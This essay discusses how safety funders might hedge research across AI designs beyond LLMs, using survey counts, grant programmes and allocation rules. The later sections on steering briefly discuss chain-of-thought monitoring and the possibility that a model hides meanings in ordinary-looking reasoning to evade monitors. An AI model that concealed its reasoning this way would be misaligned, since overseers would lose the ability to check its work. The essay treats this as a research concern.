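If a new design might leave safety researchers only months to catch up, it matters how many of them already work on something other than LLMs. No published survey counts today's safety research by architecture, so funders have to estimate the split from surveys that sort research by method or topic, and from what other funders say they pay for.

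### Counts of safety research

Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2020) came closest to surveying safety research by AI design. In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, they used research papers and media articles to map safety work by the kind of system it was about and by the technique for building that system, such as reinforcement learning. They found that the work leaned heavily towards certain paradigms and was "not sufficiently anticipatory". They wanted safety researchers to state which systems and techniques a problem applies to, so that gaps would be easier to see. Their data are older than ChatGPT, so they can't show how safety work is distributed now. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, recommended a $220,000 grant for Hernández-Orallo's project *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, an early case of a funder paying to compare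 several routes.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback and 24% were about interpretability. Only two were about "safety by design", which means building systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs of how they will behave. Delaney and colleagues also considered which work would improve a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. They concluded that safety by design would probably progress slowly without outside money, and suggested that other funders support different work from the companies. Companies don't publish all their research, so these counts may understate some kinds of work.

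The best recent survey is Arb Research's annual *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which sorts about 700 papers, posts and other items by research agenda. Some of its counts follow.

| Research agenda | Items |
|---|---|
| Attacking models to find faults | 57 |
| Sparse autoencoders and related tools | 44 |
| Measuring what models can do | 34 |
| Reverse-engineering networks | 33 |
| AI control | 22 |
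| Methods for AI on very different hardware | 7 |
| Safety of brain-like AI | 6 |
| AI with guarantees about its outputs | 5 |
| Scientist AI | 2 |

The four smallest agendas in the table are the ones most clearly meant for something other than today's LLMs. Together they have 20 items, or about 3% of the total, which is close to the budget model's assumed 4% for neglected routes. Five theoretical agendas, including agent foundations, aren't tied to a particular design and add 40 items, or about 6%.

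These percentages are rough, because an item can appear under several agendas and the number of papers is a poor measure of how many people or dollars went into them. One reader also reported that the titles listed under their own organisation's agenda were invented, although the links were right. But the counts would have to be very wrong for there to be a large body of work on other routes.

Research gaps can close quickly. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on AI control up to mid-2024, but a year later the review included 22 items on the topic from across the whole field. A funder who relied on an old survey could easily fund work that was no longer neglected.

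### What the main funders pay for

*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists eleven funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.8 billion. This total counts some money twice because funders give to one another. More than half of the total comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), so its preferences have a large effect on which routes get charitable money.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Its largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will do "rigorous alignment research". Coefficient Giving also gave $10 million towards an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians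 to work on safety. Some of that mathematics may apply to several routes, but Coefficient Giving describes hedging across arrival dates rather than across AI designs. Most of its AI teams prepare for a range of dates, and one plans specifically for AI that arrives within a few years.

Open Philanthropy's preferences in technical work are clearest in its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which offered about $40 million across 21 research areas, most of them concerning LLMs. Applicants could propose more transparent architectures, which still had to be language models, or completely new ways of aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for both and encouraged people who could apply in other areas to do so. It acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", a bias that can lock a careful funder into one route.

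The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has a wider scope. The institute launched it in July 2025 with governments, charities and companies. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says the institute chose areas it thought the safety community underrated. Applicants' work had to help prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, or help design systems that wouldn't attempt them. Both aims apply to any kind of AI. CIFAR's *Fonds d'alignement demande de propositions* (2025), a call from one of the Canadian partners, lists eleven areas, from complexity theory and cryptography to cognitive science.

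The Alignment Project has also funded at least one unusual design. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project chose 60 of more than 800 applications, with £27 million available in total. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build Scientist AI. In this design, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow. LawZero trains the checker to act as little like an agent as possible. The institute says on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

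ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Like other work on AI with guarantees, the programme aims to show that an AI's actions are safe. A separate "gatekeeper" would check the AI's proposed actions against a mathematical model of the world and allow only those it could show to be safe. It could in principle check plans from an LLM, a JEPA or an agent that learned from reward alone. The difficulty is writing a model of the world and a definition of safety that are good enough to make the guarantee meaningful.

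Schmidt Sciences, a charitable foundation, gave about $10 million to 27 safety projects in 2025. Its call for 2026 offers grants of up to $1 million and others of $1 million to $5 million or more, according to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. The programme is about frontier AI, which in practice mostly means LLMs. But Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) includes the question of when safety interventions keep working "across architectures, scales, and training regimes". Research on that question could help measure the transfer rate, the number that mattered most in the budget model.

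Totals like these are hard to compare. Transformer estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for the same year, but that figure also covers security and building up the field. Neither figure is broken down by route, and the funders are best placed to publish that breakdown.

### Rules for spreading the money

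In these programmes, the balance between routes depends mostly on which proposals arrive and how assessors judge them. Several simple rules could correct for the biases in that process.

Krakovna's rule of covering the range of reasonable assumptions corrects the habit of judging each proposal by itself. Her example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose theoretical work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that nobody else was exploring. The neglected assumptions she listed included AI that is only moderately similar to today's systems, and less popular learning methods such as evolution strategies, which make many random variations of a system and favour those that do best.

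To apply the rule, a funder needs to know what each project assumes, and *Shallow review* entries help with this. For example, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) lists about a dozen assumptions behind steering LLMs through their internal activity, including that the models learn roughly human concepts. That assumption could fail for an agent that learned from reward alone.

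*Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety* describes an exercise in which researchers scored assumptions from 1 to 10, once for how heavily safety work relied on them and once for how likely they were to hold for general AI. An assumption that safety work relies on heavily but that is unlikely to hold is worth hedging against. The researchers would have been very surprised if general AI did not learn from some kind of reward signal. LLMs later got most of their knowledge from predicting text, so a funder shouldn't put much trust in an assumption's high score just because the researchers all agree on it.

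Krakovna also mentioned a lottery, in which the funder removes weak proposals and draws the winners at random from the rest. This corrects for assessors' shared preferences, but not for what people choose to propose. If 5 of 100 good proposals concern neglected routes and the funder draws 10 winners, there is a 58% chance that none of the five wins. A separate draw for neglected routes would ensure that at least one does.

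Funders could reserve a share of their budget for neglected routes. Proposals on LLMs are easier to test and assess, so they may otherwise win every individual comparison, even when the portfolio needs something else. If Coefficient Giving reserved 5% of $1 billion, neglected routes would get $50 million, more than the £27 million in the Alignment Project's first round. Those routes might not have enough researchers to use the money well, so unspent money should carry over to the next year to keep staff from being tempted to approve weak proposals to meet the target.

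The reserve also needs staff. Coefficient Giving says its grantmaking is limited mainly by staff time, and a small grant on an unfamiliar route may take as long to assess as a large one to a familiar group. It would make sense to judge the reserved grants as a group, since most will probably achieve little. EA Funds, which is starting a fund for AI projects, expects most early-stage grants to achieve little and relies on an occasional big success to make up for the rest.

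A funder could go further and set up a separate team for a group of rival routes, as Coefficient Giving has done for the possibility that advanced AI arrives soon. The team would learn to judge proposals that LLM specialists find strange. It would also have a reason to exaggerate how likely its routes are to lead to advanced AI, so someone outside the team should set its budget.

The other rules fix a share in advance, but the right share changes as evidence comes in. The essay *Conceptual issues in AI safety* argues that bets on present-day safety work should depend on how strong people think the current paradigm is. A funder could act on this by promising extra money if a particular event happens. For example, it could commit to tripling its grants for testing continually learning systems if a leading developer releases one. Writing the condition down early makes it harder to explain the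 event away later, when staff and grantees have more invested in the old plan.

Such a promise saves less time than it may seem, because a large funder can already move money fast. Coefficient Giving approved the grant for the mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. Finding people and teaching them about a new design takes much longer, so a promise of money works best if a small team already exists to receive it.

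### Trying to influence which design wins

A funder could try to help a safer route reach advanced AI first, instead of preparing for every route. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general idea differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce danger and slowing down those that increase it, so that the protective ones arrive first.

Some people would steer development by keeping LLMs in the lead. LLMs pick up human values from text, and they learn to speak long before they are capable enough to take over, so developers can question them during training and ask for their help. The best LLMs also need so much computing power that only a few companies can build them, which makes progress easier to predict and gives governments fewer developers to watch. The brain-like AI that Byrnes imagines would lack these advantages, since it would start without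 human text and might run on one gaming chip.

The case has weak points. The internals of any large neural network are much harder to understand than hand-written rules would be. Some of the advantages also come from pretraining on human text, so they could shrink as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, even if the resulting systems are still called LLMs.

The most concrete attempt at steering concerns one feature of LLMs, their written reasoning, rather than their whole design. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and a large group of researchers from AI companies, universities and safety institutes published a paper on monitoring this reasoning. They called the ability to monitor it a fragile opportunity for safety and urged developers to consider how their training and design decisions would affect it.

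Developers now pay attention to this, but the trend is still in the wrong direction, as the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models show. No leading model is known to reason mainly in hidden states, but that may be because the method doesn't work well enough yet, not because developers are choosing to avoid it.

Funders can support the same aim with research. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals included ways to train a model that is very weak in a single pass through its layers but much stronger when it reasons at length in words. Such a model would have to write down its intermediate steps to solve a hard problem, and a monitor could read them. If the model could solve the problem without writing the steps down, any steps it did write might not reflect how it reached its answer.

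### Whether safety money can change the outcome

The obvious objection to steering is that commercial pressure is far stronger than any pressure a safety funder can apply. The $1.8 billion expected from safety funders is less than 1% of what companies spend each year on chips and data centres. Safety teams are also small inside the companies. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts them at under 5% of staff at one of five large developers and under 1% at another. The US government far outspent private investors when it steered nuclear power towards light-water reactors, but safety funders have far less money than the companies they would be trying to steer.

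A small amount of money can still matter if the safer design is also more useful. Delaney and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety technique but also made models more helpful. Companies then had their own reasons to use it. A funder who wants developers to keep written reasoning may therefore achieve more by showing that a readable model can perform as well as others than by asking companies to accept a worse one. In 2024, many jurisdictions were considering rules that would require AI to explain its decisions in important settings. Such rules would also make readable designs more valuable to the companies that sell them.

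Steering could also favour the wrong design. Safety evidence comes from today's systems, and Open Philanthropy notes in its call that most current techniques depend on the AI being unable to completely outsmart people. A design that is easy to supervise at one level of ability may not be at the next. For example, a model that reasons in writing might learn to put hidden meanings into ordinary-looking sentences. Open Philanthropy listed research on this among its favourite topics. If the field had settled on a design because its reasoning was readable, switching would be hard once that reasoning could no longer be trusted. In the meantime, the apparent safety might have encouraged companies to give the system more power.

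### When safety work helps a rival along

Hedging can steer development by accident, because safety research on a rival route may help people build it. In the earlier invented example, safety research that cut a rival's chance of causing a catastrophe from 50% to 40% lowered the total risk from 18% to 16%. Now suppose the research also makes the rival more likely to win. The chance of catastrophe is only 10% if LLMs win, so each percentage point that moves from LLMs to the rival adds

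0.01 × (40% − 10%) = 0.3 percentage points

to the total risk. The benefit of 2 percentage points disappears once the rival's chance has risen by about 6.7 points, from 20% to 26.7%.

One safety grant could hardly have that effect on world models, because their developers have already raised billions of dollars and another million would make little difference. The effect is more likely for brain-like AI, because few people work on it and, if Byrnes is right, what it lacks is an idea, which a single paper could supply. Careless research can therefore do the most harm on the routes with the least safety research, which partly offsets the high value that the budget model gives to work on them.

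How much safety research helps developers also depends on the kind of project. A study of which rewards would give an agent good goals helps a developer less than a study of how to make the agent learn faster. Work on safer designs is harder to separate from building them, because someone has to show that the design works. For example, Open Philanthropy required proposals for more transparent architectures to aim for a model at least as good as Pythia, a family of small language models.

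Safety funding can speed up the leading route too. One Alignment Project grant supports Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to make the results of training easier to predict. They will also test whether a change to the transformer's attention blocks makes training faster and improves performance. The project may well be worth funding, but a funder should count faster progress as a drawback.

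Keeping results private would reduce the risk, but a neglected field needs published work to attract newcomers, and developers can't use safety research they never see. A funder could publish descriptions of the problems and tests for dangerous behaviour, while asking outside experts to review anything that might improve the learning algorithm.

### Steering and hedging together

Even when both work, steering and hedging partly replace each other. In the same example, steering that cut the rival's chance of winning from 20% to 15% would lower the total risk to 16%, just as the safety research does. Doing both gives

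0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 40% = 14.5%.

The combined reduction is 3.5 points instead of 4, because safety research on the rival is worth less when the rival is less likely to win. A funder who is confident of steering development successfully therefore needs to hedge less, but nobody has good grounds for that confidence yet.

Hedging and steering conflict most when steering means discouraging work on a rival route. Safety researchers may avoid the route along with everyone else, and if a company pursues it anyway, nobody will be ready. A public campaign against a design could also draw attention to how powerful its opponents think it would be. Hedging can undermine steering too, because a new research field with conferences and doctoral students makes a route look more respectable.

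The same research can help a funder both prepare for several routes and steer development toward safer ones. Running one set of safety tests on LLMs, hybrids and small world models would help a funder prepare for each of them, and would also provide evidence about which is safer. Without that evidence, a funder who tries to steer is mostly guessing. LawZero's Scientist AI is both a hedge against the failure of today's methods and an attempt to give developers a safer option.

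Funders can also combine hedging more easily with steering towards a feature than with steering towards a whole design. A developer could replace the transformer with a hybrid or a diffusion model and still keep written reasoning, or keep the weights fixed after release. Safety methods that depend on those features would remain useful. Persuading developers to keep the features would raise the transfer rate, so a funder would have less new work to pay for on each route.
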